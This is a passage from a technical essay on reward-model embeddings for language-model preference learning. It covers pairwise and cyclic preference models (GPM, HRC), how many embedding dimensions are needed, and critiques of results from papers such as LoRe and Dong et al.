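The first term is a linear score, the second penalises the embedding's length, and the third is the same for every trajectory. If all embeddings have length 1, the penalty is also constant, and ranking trajectories by distance to the ideal point gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity to it.

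Changing the readout after training may not recover the lost information, because a loss based only on cosine similarity doesn't train the embedding's length to represent anything. A developer who wants length to represent quality has to include a loss that depends on length.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Coombs's ideal-point model to represent people who disagree. One version of its reward model measures the squared distance between a response and a fixed ideal point. Another measures the angle between the response and an ideal that depends on the prompt, normalising both vectors and so discarding their lengths. Each user's ideal is a weighted average of a few shared points, so the system learns only the weights for a new user. A linear head on word count can only favour longer or shorter answers without limit, whereas ideal points allow one user to want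 about 100 words and another about 300.

### A score for the pair

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model (GPM), which scores two responses against each other. It gives each response an embedding v with 2k coordinates, grouped into k blocks of two. An operator R rotates every block by a quarter turn, from (a₁, a₂) to (−a₂, a₁). The score for preferring A to B is the dot product of A's rotated embedding with B's embedding, which in one block is

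s(A, B) = (−a₂, a₁) · (b₁, b₂) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If both vectors have length 1, this is the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. A therefore beats B when B lies less than half a turn ahead. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, and a response scores 0 against itself. (The paper's implementation uses the opposite sign, which only mirrors the picture.)

With several blocks, the total is a weighted sum:

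s(A, B) = λ₁(x) s₁(A, B) + … + λₖ(x) sₖ(A, B).

A small network computes the non-negative weights λ from the prompt x alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the blocks may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, with the weights adjusting how much each matters for a given prompt, but they don't test this directly. The preference probability is σ(s/β), and they set the temperature β to 0.1.

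Earlier models could represent cycles by processing both responses together, but they need a separate pass through the language model for every pair, or 120 passes for 16 responses. Their result can also depend on which response comes first. GPM needs only 16 passes, followed by arithmetic on the embeddings, which takes little compute.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case with one block. If each response's embedding is (r, c), where r is its reward and c a positive constant, the score is

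s(A, B) = r(A)c − c r(B) = c (r(A) − r(B)).

This construction needs embeddings of different lengths, but the implemented GPM scales every embedding to length 1. It can still approximate Bradley-Terry by using a large weight and placing responses along a short arc, where the sine of an angle is nearly proportional to the angle. Over a wide arc, a response 90 degrees behind another beats it by the maximum score of 1, but one 170 degrees behind wins by only 0.17.

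Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings of this kind can reproduce any table of pairwise scores. For n responses, one construction uses 2n coordinates: n to identify the response and n to hold its row of the table, with each score halved. A second theorem reduces this to n coordinates when n is even. Both results allow embeddings of any length and concern a fixed list of responses, so they don't establish that eight coordinates are enough for all the responses a language model might write.

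### Rock, paper, scissors

The simplest cycle fits in one block. Place the three options 120 degrees apart: rock at (1, 0), scissors at (−0.5, 0.87) and paper at (−0.5, −0.87). Then

s(rock, scissors) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87,

and scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same result. At a temperature of 1, each correct winner gets a probability of σ(0.87) = 0.70. At GPM's temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.9998.

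With scalar rewards, the differences r(rock) − r(scissors), r(scissors) − r(paper) and r(paper) − r(rock) always add up to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three are zero, so the best scalar reward model gives each option in a pair a probability of 0.5. A scalar model can do better than chance if only the predicted winner counts, because ranking rock first, scissors second and paper third predicts two of the three contests correctly, though no ranking predicts all three.

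### Results on cyclic data and RewardBench

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created cycles by switching the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. GPM reached 100 per cent accuracy on all four, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent.

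Three of the Bradley-Terry model's four results are close to 66.7 per cent, the highest accuracy any ranking can achieve on three-way cycles, although the paper compares the model to random guessing. The datasets had only 216 to 363 examples, and GPM trained on them for 50 epochs. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs. The experiment therefore shows GPM can fit cycles, but it is weak evidence that GPM can predict them among unfamiliar responses.

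They also trained both models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Huang, Li and colleagues later reran part of this comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Coordinates | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B, rerun | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 74.9 | 79.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
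| 2 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.6 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 82.3 | – | 91.9 | – |
| 8 | 81.0 | – | 91.9 | – |

In the original results, moving from a scalar to two coordinates produced most of the gain, and further coordinates added at most two points. In the rerun, the two-coordinate GPM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model on Gemma shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2, mainly because the Bradley-Terry model did much better. The temperature may be responsible, since Huang and colleagues divide every model's score by 0.1 during training, while Zhang and colleagues give the Bradley-Terry loss without a temperature.

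RewardBench compares one chosen response with one rejected response at a time, so a scalar reward could in principle get every pair right, and cyclic preferences in the test cannot explain the remaining lead. The prompt-dependent weights may explain part of it. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from the eight-coordinate Llama model, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 90.6 per cent, the same as Bradley-Terry.

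In the same experiments, scaling every embedding to length 1 in models with prompt-dependent weights improved Llama's accuracy at all four sizes but reduced Gemma's at three of the four. The lengths of Gemma's embeddings may have carried useful information, or letting the lengths vary may have made the model easier to train.

### A fourth option that beats all three

Suppose three answers to a medical question form a cycle because each has a different strength in style. A fourth is the only one without a dangerous error, so it should beat all of them. One block cannot represent this. The vectors for rock, scissors and paper add up to (0, 0), and the score is linear in each vector, so for any fourth option D,

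s(D, rock) + s(D, scissors) + s(D, paper) = s(D, (0, 0)) = 0.

If D beats one option, it must lose to another. For example, D at −90 degrees beats rock by 1 but loses to scissors and paper by 0.5 each. Making D's vector longer enlarges its losses along with its wins.

Huang and colleagues prove this for cycles of any length in one block. A cycle has to go all the way round the circle, but an option can beat only vectors within the half-circle ahead of it. They also show that two blocks can solve the problem. The first block holds the cycle, with D at (0, 0). In the second block, rock, scissors and paper are all at (1, 0), and D is at (0, −1). The three options then score 0 against one another in the second block, and D beats each of them by 1.

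Their theorem also states that, for any fixed number of blocks, some cycles allow no such winner. Their proof does not establish this. It uses an embedding in which every block contains an identical copy of the cycle, and shows that no D can beat every member of the cycle. But the same scores would fit into one block, leaving the other blocks free for D.

A different example does support the claim, but only if the model must reproduce the exact scores. Five options are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next two and loses to the other two by the same margin. Reproducing these scores takes all four coordinates of two blocks, and the five vectors must then add up to zero, so no sixth option can beat them all. If the model only has to predict the winners, the five options fit into one block at intervals of 72 degrees, which again leaves the second block free.

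### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a scalar reward to the pairwise score:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B).

Here c is a GPM score, and the whole model is called Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC). With one block of unit vectors and a weight of 1, c never falls below −1, so D wins every contest if its reward is more than 1 above those of the other options. HRC clips the reward to a fixed range, which limits this advantage in practice.

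HRC relies on a result from game theory that any antisymmetric score splits uniquely into a transitive part, r(A) − r(B), and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every option. The reward r(A) is A's average score against the population of options. Suppose the three options beat one another in a cycle by 0.87, and D beats each of them by 1. D's average over all four options, counting 0 against itself, is 0.75, and each of the others averages −0.25. The difference of 1 is the transitive part and accounts for D's wins, while the cycle of 0.87s is the cyclic part.

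The split is unique only for a given population. In a population with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors, each has a reward of 0. If scissors make up half and the other two a quarter each, rock's reward rises to 0.22 and paper's falls to −0.22, even though the result of every contest stays the same. So a reward that looks like overall quality can partly reflect which responses were common in the data.

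In HRC, the vector part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked a Gemma model with two-coordinate embeddings and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, so the vector part contained some of the ranking. To inspect the scalar and vector parts separately, a developer could subtract the average from every vector and move the resulting difference into the scalar reward, which would leave the total scores unchanged.

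The cyclic part of a pairwise score does not always make the preferences cyclic. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives an example in which, with equal weights on the transitive and cyclic parts, option 1 beats option 2 by 2, option 2 beats option 3 by 2, and option 1 beats option 3 by only 1. The ranking is consistent, but scalar rewards would require the last margin to be 4. Pairwise scores may therefore help fit margins even where nobody's preferences are cyclic.

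Huang and colleagues tested HRC on synthetic data in which three responses form a preference cycle and a fourth beats all three. HRC learned to recognise the overall winner faster than a four-coordinate GPM and reached higher final accuracy. A two-coordinate GPM failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts.

The evidence from RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses, is weaker:

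| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| HRC, 2 coordinates plus a reward | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| HRC, 4 coordinates plus a reward | 57.1% | 70.7% |

HRC leads by about one point, while GPM has no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry. Small design changes had effects of similar size. For instance, removing the unit-length rule from the larger Llama version of HRC raised its average to 71.3 per cent, above every model in the table. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers. Those percentages match a test of 102 prompts, which would mean that HRC on Llama got 76 right and Bradley-Terry 75.

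### Are cycles a signal or noise?

Random errors create cycles easily. If the true order is A, B, C and annotators get each comparison wrong independently with probability e, the three labels form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16 per cent when e is 20 per cent. Errors also affect the cyclic part more than the ranking. Ten options have 45 pairwise scores, with 9 dimensions for the ranking and 36 for the cyclic part, so independent errors of equal size put 80 per cent of their variance, on average, into the cyclic part.

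*Voting with the Graph* (2025) attributes cycles in AI judges' preferences to random error. It reports cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of evaluations and removes comparisons until no cycles remain. If each evaluation covered three responses with a clear true order, error rates of about 5 to 10 per cent would be enough to produce that many cycles. However, the attribution depends on a noise model that the paper assumes, and AI judges may behave differently from groups of people.

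*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles in preference data in much the same way. When labels form a cycle, its pipeline corrects or down-weights those that contradict a trusted reward model, then trains a Bradley-Terry model on the result. This can remove mistakes, but scalar scores contradict at least one label in every cycle, so the contradiction is not evidence that the cycle was a mistake.

Older data on human choices suggest that the number of labels strongly affects how many preference cycles appear. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, counted cycles in seven datasets of preferences, votes and games. A dataset of 10 kinds of sushi, with about 2,200 comparisons per pair on average, contained no three-way cycles. In another, with 100 kinds of sushi and only about five comparisons per pair, 92 of the 100 were in at least one cycle.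 Some of this difference is due to the number of options. More labels don't always remove cycles, though. In a dataset of 100 jokes with about 180 comparisons per pair, 97 jokes were in a cycle, although cycles were much rarer overall.

Duan and colleagues also fitted a model that, like HRC, combines each option's own strength with a pairwise term. On the five datasets where they report accuracy, it beat Bradley-Terry by at most 0.26 percentage points, less than the reported uncertainty. Even where cycles are common, modelling them may barely improve average accuracy, because many cycles involve options that are almost equally good.

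The best argument for keeping cycles is that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three annotators rank the same three replies from best to worst. The first ranks them concise, detailed, friendly; the second detailed, friendly, concise; and the third friendly, concise, detailed. By two votes to one, the group prefers concise to detailed, detailed to friendly, and friendly to concise. Asking the same three people again would give the same cycle. Removing one of the majority preferences would make the data consistent, but it would overrule two of the three annotators on that comparison.

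Such a cycle is a real property of the group, but it disappears once the model receives the annotator's identity as an input, since a scalar reward fits each annotator perfectly. Likewise, the cycles that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback would disappear if the model received the criterion as an input. They also present two examples meant to show that cycles can occur without a change of criterion, but they explain each cycle by suggesting that different evaluators might value different things, and they give no pairwise votes. In the first example, the four ratings add up to 14, 13 and 17 for the three responses, which ranks them without a cycle.

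On this evidence, most cycles in language-model preference data are probably noise or the result of a missing variable, such as the annotator or the criterion. No study described here collected repeated human labels on model responses and found cycles that persisted within one person and one criterion. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, but a developer with a suspicious cycle can start with the simpler step of collecting more labels for the pairs in it. If the cycle disappears, it was noise; otherwise, the next step is to separate the labels by annotator and criterion, and to use personal weights or ideal points if that resolves it. A skew-symmetric score is needed if the cycle remains after both steps, or if the developer cannot tell annotators apart and has to model the group as a whole. *General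 Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on this kind of score directly, block by block.

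## How many dimensions the embedding needs

The number of coordinates in an embedding, d, limits which scores any readout can compute from it. The developer of a language reward model rarely chooses d, because the embedding is the language model's own internal state. A developer must choose d when building a shared space for critiques or a small set of reward directions for many users.

A flexible encoder can store one fixed reward in a single coordinate, so the embedding needs more dimensions only when it has to support many different evaluations, such as critiques, users' preferences or criteria. The number depends on whether the embedding must reproduce the scores exactly, preserve only their order, or preserve their order with a clear margin.

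### Exact scores and orderings

The dot products of trajectory and evaluation embeddings form a table with one row per trajectory and one column per evaluation. If the embeddings have d coordinates, every column of the table is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so the table has rank at most d. The embeddings can therefore reproduce a given table of scores exactly only if d is at least that table's rank. For example, if each of 1,000 trajectories has its own critique, which should score 1 on that trajectory and 0 on all the others, the table has rank 1,000 and exact scores require at least 1,000 coordinates.

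If each critique only has to rank its own trajectory first, two dimensions are enough. The trajectories can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each critique given the same vector as its trajectory. Each critique then has a similarity of 1 to its own trajectory and less to every other. But with 1,000 trajectories, neighbours are only 0.36 degrees apart, so a critique's similarity to the nearest wrong trajectory is 0.99998. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of preferring the right trajectory to that neighbour is only 0.50005, and a very small error in an embedding could change the ranking.

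The same distinction applies to users, with their weight vectors in place of the critiques. With one coordinate, a linear head can sort trajectories in only two ways, ascending or descending. Two coordinates allow all six orderings of three trajectories, but at most 12 of the 24 orderings of four. To allow every ordering of n trajectories, the embedding needs n − 1 coordinates. This is an upper limit, and a group of users may need fewer, since few groups include someone who holds each possible ordering.

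### The cost of a margin

Search engines that use embeddings have the same problem, with queries in place of critiques and documents in place of trajectories. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the embeddings need if every possible group of k documents is the right answer to some query. They used vectors of length 1 and required each query to score every relevant document at least 2γ above every irrelevant one, where γ is the margin.

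Translated to critiques, take 1,000 trajectories, groups of two and a margin of 0.1. There are 499,500 possible pairs of trajectories, and each pair needs a critique that fits those two and no others. The argument then has three steps:

1. Take two different pairs, with trajectory i only in the first and trajectory j only in the second. The first pair's critique scores i above j by at least 0.2, and the second pair's critique scores j above i by at least 0.2. Since i and j are at most 2 apart, the two critique vectors must be at least 0.2 apart.
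2. Balls of radius 0.1 around the 499,500 critique vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1.1.
3. In d dimensions, the large ball has 11^d times the volume of a small one, so 11^d must be at least 499,500. Five dimensions give only 161,051, and six give 1,771,561.

The embedding therefore needs at least 6 coordinates. The general formula is

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

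where C(n, k) is the number of groups of k that one can form from n items. The bound grows slowly. With a million trajectories it is only 12.

Six coordinates meet the lower bound but seem to be too few in practice. Weller and colleagues tested this without text, by adjusting the vectors directly with the InfoNCE loss until every pair of items had a query that retrieved it. With 100 items they needed more than 18 coordinates, although the bound for that case is 4. A cubic curve fitted to their results suggests that 1,024 coordinates would suffice for about 4 million items and 4,096 for about 250 million. These figures extrapolate a long way from small experiments and cover only the retrieval of pairs.

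Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a more optimistic answer. They start from a 1980s result that 2k + 1 coordinates are enough to separate every group of k items from the rest, however many items there are, if the margin can be arbitrarily small. Five coordinates are therefore enough for pairs. One construction gives each trajectory its own number t and the coordinates (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). A critique's vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its score for a trajectory is the polynomial's value at t. The polynomial c − (t − a)²(t − b)², with a small enough positive c, singles out the trajectories at t = a and t = b because it is positive there and negative at every other trajectory.

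For 1,000 items and groups of two, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ with five coordinates. The largest margin possible with any number of coordinates is about 1/(2√k) for groups of k. Their main result is that a number of coordinates proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of that margin for every group of k among n items. For small groups, going from a thousand trajectories to a million roughly doubles the number of coordinates needed.

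This result also changes how to interpret the larger numbers in Weller and colleagues' paper. For 1,000 items, groups of 100 and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives a minimum of 135 coordinates. But if the margin must hold for every possible group of 100, it can be at most about 0.05, so no number of coordinates would achieve 0.1.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the loss. Bangachev and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss, which treats each combination of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. After 100,000 training steps, the sigmoid loss separated all the groups in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE did, and with larger margins. Part of the gap between 4 and 18 coordinates in the earlier experiment may therefore come from InfoNCE, which CARP also uses to match critiques to stories.

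A reasonable margin is worth some extra dimensions. An encoder never computes the ideal vector exactly, and the margin determines how large an error it can make before a critique fits the wrong trajectory. A margin also helps with new evaluations. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if every group of k has a matching query with margin m, then every group of up to k + 2mk can have one as well. For example, if k is 20 and the margin is 0.1, the result extends to groups of 24.

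These theorems assume that any group of trajectories might need its own critique, but actual critiques follow patterns. "Too long" may fit hundreds of trajectories, and one coordinate for length is enough to find them all. The required d therefore depends much more on the number of independent qualities that evaluations refer to than on the number of trajectories or critiques. Evaluations come closer to the worst case when they pick out unusual combinations of details, such as "correct, but cites a retracted study and ignores the patient's age".

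### Two parts of the excess loss

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that when one scalar reward is trained on many people's preferences, a richer embedding has a drawback as well as a benefit, and that the best embedding dimension is often intermediate.

Let p(A, B) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B. The best conceivable model would predict p for every pair, and a reward model's excess loss is how much worse it does than that. If the encoder gives two responses the same embedding, the score head must give them the same reward. Let p̃(A, B) be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from the pair (A, B). Dong and colleagues show that

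excess loss = average KL( p ‖ p̃ ) + average KL( p̃ ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) ).

KL( p ‖ q ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting probability q when the true probability is p:

KL( p ‖ q ) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from merging responses that people treat differently. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that no scalar reward can reproduce, even after the merging. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all pairs the embedding merges, so only their average p affects how well that prediction fits.

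In the paper's example, three responses have two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). Annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. A coarse embedding keeps only the first feature, so it merges A with C, while a fine embedding keeps both features.

With the coarse embedding, the pairs (A, B) and (C, B) look the same. Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so p̃ is 1/2. It is also 1/2 for A against C, which share an embedding. Equal rewards reproduce p̃ perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss for each distinct pair is

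KL( 2/3 ‖ 1/2 ) = (2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) = 0.057 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. With the fine embedding, p̃ equals p and the embedding loss is zero. The preferences form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, however, so the best scalar reward still predicts 1/2 for each pair, and the loss is again 0.057.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
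|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In this case, the richer embedding moved all of the loss from one column to the other but left the total unchanged.

### Can a richer embedding make the total worse?

Dong and colleagues assume that the embeddings are nested, so that any two responses with different embeddings in d dimensions also have different embeddings in d + 1. From this they prove a lower bound on the embedding loss that falls as d grows, and a lower bound on the agreement cost that rises. They conclude that an embedding of intermediate size can be better than both the smallest and the largest.

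One objection is that the best total loss can't rise with dimension if the embeddings are nested and the score head can be any function. Every reward available with the coarse embedding is then also available with the fine one, because the head doesn't have to use the new coordinate. The same holds for a linear head on the first d coordinates, which can give the new coordinate zero weight. Agreement cost may rise, but for the best-fitting reward it never rises by more than the embedding loss falls.

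The lower bounds don't contradict this. Let e be the mean squared difference between p and p̃. The embedding loss is at least 2e. The bound on the agreement cost depends on how often three responses form a cycle in which each wins with probability at least 1/2 + δ, and on ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). Adding the two bounds gives

excess loss ≥ constant − (3ℓ²/(2δ²) − 2) · e.

Since ℓ is always at least 4δ, the bracket is always at least 22. As the embedding improves and e falls, this combined bound rises steadily, with no minimum in between. The true loss need not rise with it, because the bound is further below the loss when the embedding is coarse. The bound can be loose even when the embedding is perfect. In the three-response example, the bound on the agreement cost with the fine embedding is 0.012, while the true value is 0.038 when averaged over all draws, including those that pair a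 response with itself.

The theorems also cover only rewards in what Dong and colleagues call a "feasibility class", where the predicted probability for a pair is never more extreme than p̃ for that pair. If annotators split 70 to 30, the reward may predict anything from 0.3 to 0.7. This condition can create an optimal intermediate dimension where none would otherwise exist, although Dong and colleagues call it mild.

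Suppose annotators are evenly split between X and Y and between Y and Z, but 90 per cent prefer X to Z. The table gives the lowest possible excess loss, averaged over the three pairs, for three nested embeddings.

| Embedding | Any reward allowed | Feasibility class only |
|---|---|---|
| All three merged | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| X separate, Y and Z merged | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| All three separate | 0.049 | 0.123 |

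With all three responses separate, the even splits force X and Y to have equal rewards, and likewise Y and Z. X and Z must then have equal rewards too, so the reward model can't use the strongest preference in the data. An unrestricted reward would put X slightly above Y and Y slightly above Z, which slightly misfits two of the pairs but has the lowest loss in the table. The middle embedding is best only because the rule excludes this reward. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so the example also shows that margins alone can cause an agreement cost.

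### Where the minimum in the experiments comes from

Dong and colleagues also report a minimum in their experiments. For the synthetic data, they built several types of annotator whose tastes combine a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differs between types, and noise. They gave each item a random binary code and used its first d bits as the embedding. They also used joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot answers (MT-Bench), and embedded these items with pretrained sentence encoders. As d increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every case. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

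The feasibility class is an unlikely cause, because their description of the fitting doesn't mention it. They gave each group of merged items one score and adjusted the scores by gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss.

Limited data doesn't explain the result either. Overfitting raises the loss on new comparisons, but the paper describes no held-out split and estimates the losses on real data from the full datasets. Noisy win rates can raise the agreement cost by creating false cycles, but they can't make the best total rise as the embedding gets finer, because a finer embedding can copy a coarser reward for any table of win rates, including a noisy one.

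The remaining explanation is the fitting procedure. If the codes are nested, as they are by construction in the synthetic experiment, and the total still goes up, then the fitted reward at the higher dimension was worse than another available one. The most likely reason is that gradient descent stopped too early. The learning rate started at 0.05 and decayed, and the paper doesn't give the number of steps. If the loss is an average over pairs, the gradient for each group's score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of groups, so finer embeddings need more steps to fit equally well. Other possible causes are sampling error in the synthetic estimates and weighting pairs differently when averaging and when fitting. Starting each fit from the solution for the next coarser embedding would test for early stopping directly, because the loss could then only go down and any minimum caused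 by slow convergence would disappear.

The curves for DPO have a different explanation. Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed as d changed, computed its implicit reward for each item, and averaged that reward within each group. The averaged reward is constant and harmless when all items are in one group, but the policy's errors count in full when every item is separate. Some averaging can reduce those errors, so the total may well be lowest in the middle. That minimum would reflect the quality of one fixed policy, not a limit on what a richer embedding can support.

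They also examined retraining the embedding and reward while the mix of responses shifts towards those with high rewards. They prove that the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have equal rewards, and in ten rounds on synthetic data the total loss rose. Neither result identifies a best dimension. The proof holds for any reward model at any dimension, because unequal rewards would keep shifting the mix, and the experiment compares losses on a different set of responses in each round.

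Another difficulty is that "dimension" in these experiments means the number of bits in a code, so a ten-dimensional embedding can distinguish at most 1,024 groups of responses. A real reward model's coordinates are continuous, and two different responses almost never have exactly the same value in even one of them. By the paper's definition, a single continuous coordinate would therefore usually make the embedding loss zero. In practice, a low-dimensional embedding is limited because the score head is linear or at least smooth, so it has to give similar scores to responses with similar embeddings. The paper's exact decomposition doesn't cover that limit.

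The decomposition still helps diagnose excess loss. If most of the excess loss is agreement cost, extra coordinates won't reduce it as long as the model outputs one scalar reward for everyone. The developer would do better to give the model the annotator's identity or to use a pairwise score such as the General Preference Model's. If most of the excess loss is embedding loss, a richer embedding is worth trying. The paper gives no good reason to choose a smaller embedding when the larger one contains it and there is enough data to fit both.

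### How many directions users' preferences occupy

With many users, the relevant table has one row per user and one column per response, and its rank is the number of shared directions needed to represent their rewards. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds these shared directions into the reward model. It starts from a frozen embedding e with 4,096 coordinates and learns a matrix that maps it to B "basis rewards". Each user's reward is a weighted average of these, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a new user, the system fits only the B weights, using a handful of comparisons.

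Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of basis rewards, B, from values between 2 and 50, but they don't report the chosen value, which limits the paper's guidance on dimension. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, LoRe predicted 93.8 per cent of preferences correctly, compared with 86.4 per cent for one shared reward. But the simulated tastes were mixtures of ten existing reward models, so ten basis rewards were guaranteed to be enough. On comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 real workers, with 150 training examples for each worker in the training group, LoRe predicted 66.5 per cent correctly and the shared reward 63.7 per cent.

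The paper's most striking result was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, where LoRe scored 71.0 per cent and a shared reward scored 62.5. Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the released code that undermines this comparison. The code formatted chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response without learning anything about preferences. When they formatted both alike, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the problem had affected the published figures.

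Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes a user's reward as

r_u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u).

V has K columns, each a direction in the embedding space. All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Both can be negative. The experiments on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, used 200 users and K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20. Accuracy was about 67 per cent for every K, 3 percentage points above the pretrained reward model. Removing the users' deviations had no measurable effect, so one shared direction accounted for the whole improvement.

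LoRe on the same data was 0.4 points below the pretrained model at rank 1 and about 3.2 points below it at rank 5 and above. It correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of its training comparisons but only about 61 per cent of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5 and 67 per cent for Reward Basis Decomposition. The difference comes from regularisation, because Reward Basis Decomposition penalises large reward vectors, so unused directions do little damage, while LoRe used the extra directions to memorise its training data.

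Personal weights didn't help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts on 140 users and then learned a deviation for each of 60 others. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared direction alone when each person gave five comparisons, and 0.5 points lower with 50. The drop at five comparisons is within the reported uncertainty, but personal weights didn't improve accuracy at any number of comparisons.

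The method did find further directions for synthetic users with planted tastes, which is some evidence that a flat curve doesn't just reflect an inability to find them. Eldagla and colleagues built those tastes from ten concepts, and users disagreed on 37 per cent of the response pairs. Accuracy rose with rank and levelled off by K = 4, fewer than ten probably because the concepts overlap. The test also shows that basis counts from different methods aren't comparable. With one direction, LoRe scored 50.9 per cent and Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0, but LoRe reached 88.8 with two. Two users with opposite tastes need two directions if weights can't be negative, but can share one if they can.

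The directions are less well defined than their number. Any invertible mixture of V's columns gives the same predictions after a matching change in the weights, so a single column has no meaning on its own. Even the shared direction depends on the sample. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it separately to two halves of 941 users and got vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.37. But the two vectors' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each vector predicted the other half's preferences almost as well as those of its own half. This is probably because the embeddings vary very little along most of their 4,096 coordinates, so the weights can differ there with little effect on the scores. Weight vectors that look different are therefore weak evidence that users need separate dimensions.

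### Principal components of preference differences

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* skips the training and looks for the directions by analysing the difference embeddings of about 550,000 preference pairs. The method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. An embedding with 2,048 coordinates gives 2,048 linear heads, ordered from most variance to least.

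With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the first head alone scored 73.5 per cent on RewardBench, about the same as an ordinary trained head (73.3). Other heads did better on particular qualities. The tenth picked the more humorous response 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for the trained head. Among the first 100 heads, most of the best ones were in the first 40. The researchers chose the best head for each quality using the test data, with as few as about 80 examples per quality, so these scores are somewhat too high. But the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 65 per cent, so luck alone can't explain the 96.4.

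To adapt to a new preference, the method weights the heads by how well they fit a few examples. Accuracy rose with the number of heads up to about 100 and then levelled off. With only three examples, fewer heads sometimes worked better, probably because three comparisons are too few to identify which of 100 heads should get weight. With five examples and 100 heads, Gemma averaged 90.0 per cent on five qualities, compared with 71.4 for the single trained head. Using 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8, so for this model most of the gain came from having many directions and the rest from choosing them by variance.

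One experiment needed a hundred directions and the other needed only one, partly because they tested different kinds of preferences. The principal-component test used preferences for humour in some comparisons and for scientific rigour in others, so the preferences differed by design. Eldagla and colleagues used people's overall preferences, which were much the same as far as these embeddings could show. The principal-component method also allows only positive weights, which increases the number of heads it needs. The number of useful dimensions depends on how much the evaluations disagree, and a developer can't infer it from the size of the language model.

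The choice of embedding matters as well as its number of dimensions. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) compared hand-chosen embeddings of trajectories in control tasks. Embeddings that aligned better with the true reward gave significantly better results, both for the paper's method and for the baseline. Variance is an imperfect guide to this alignment, because a difference that matters a lot to people may be rare in the data or barely change the embedding.

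### A procedure for choosing d

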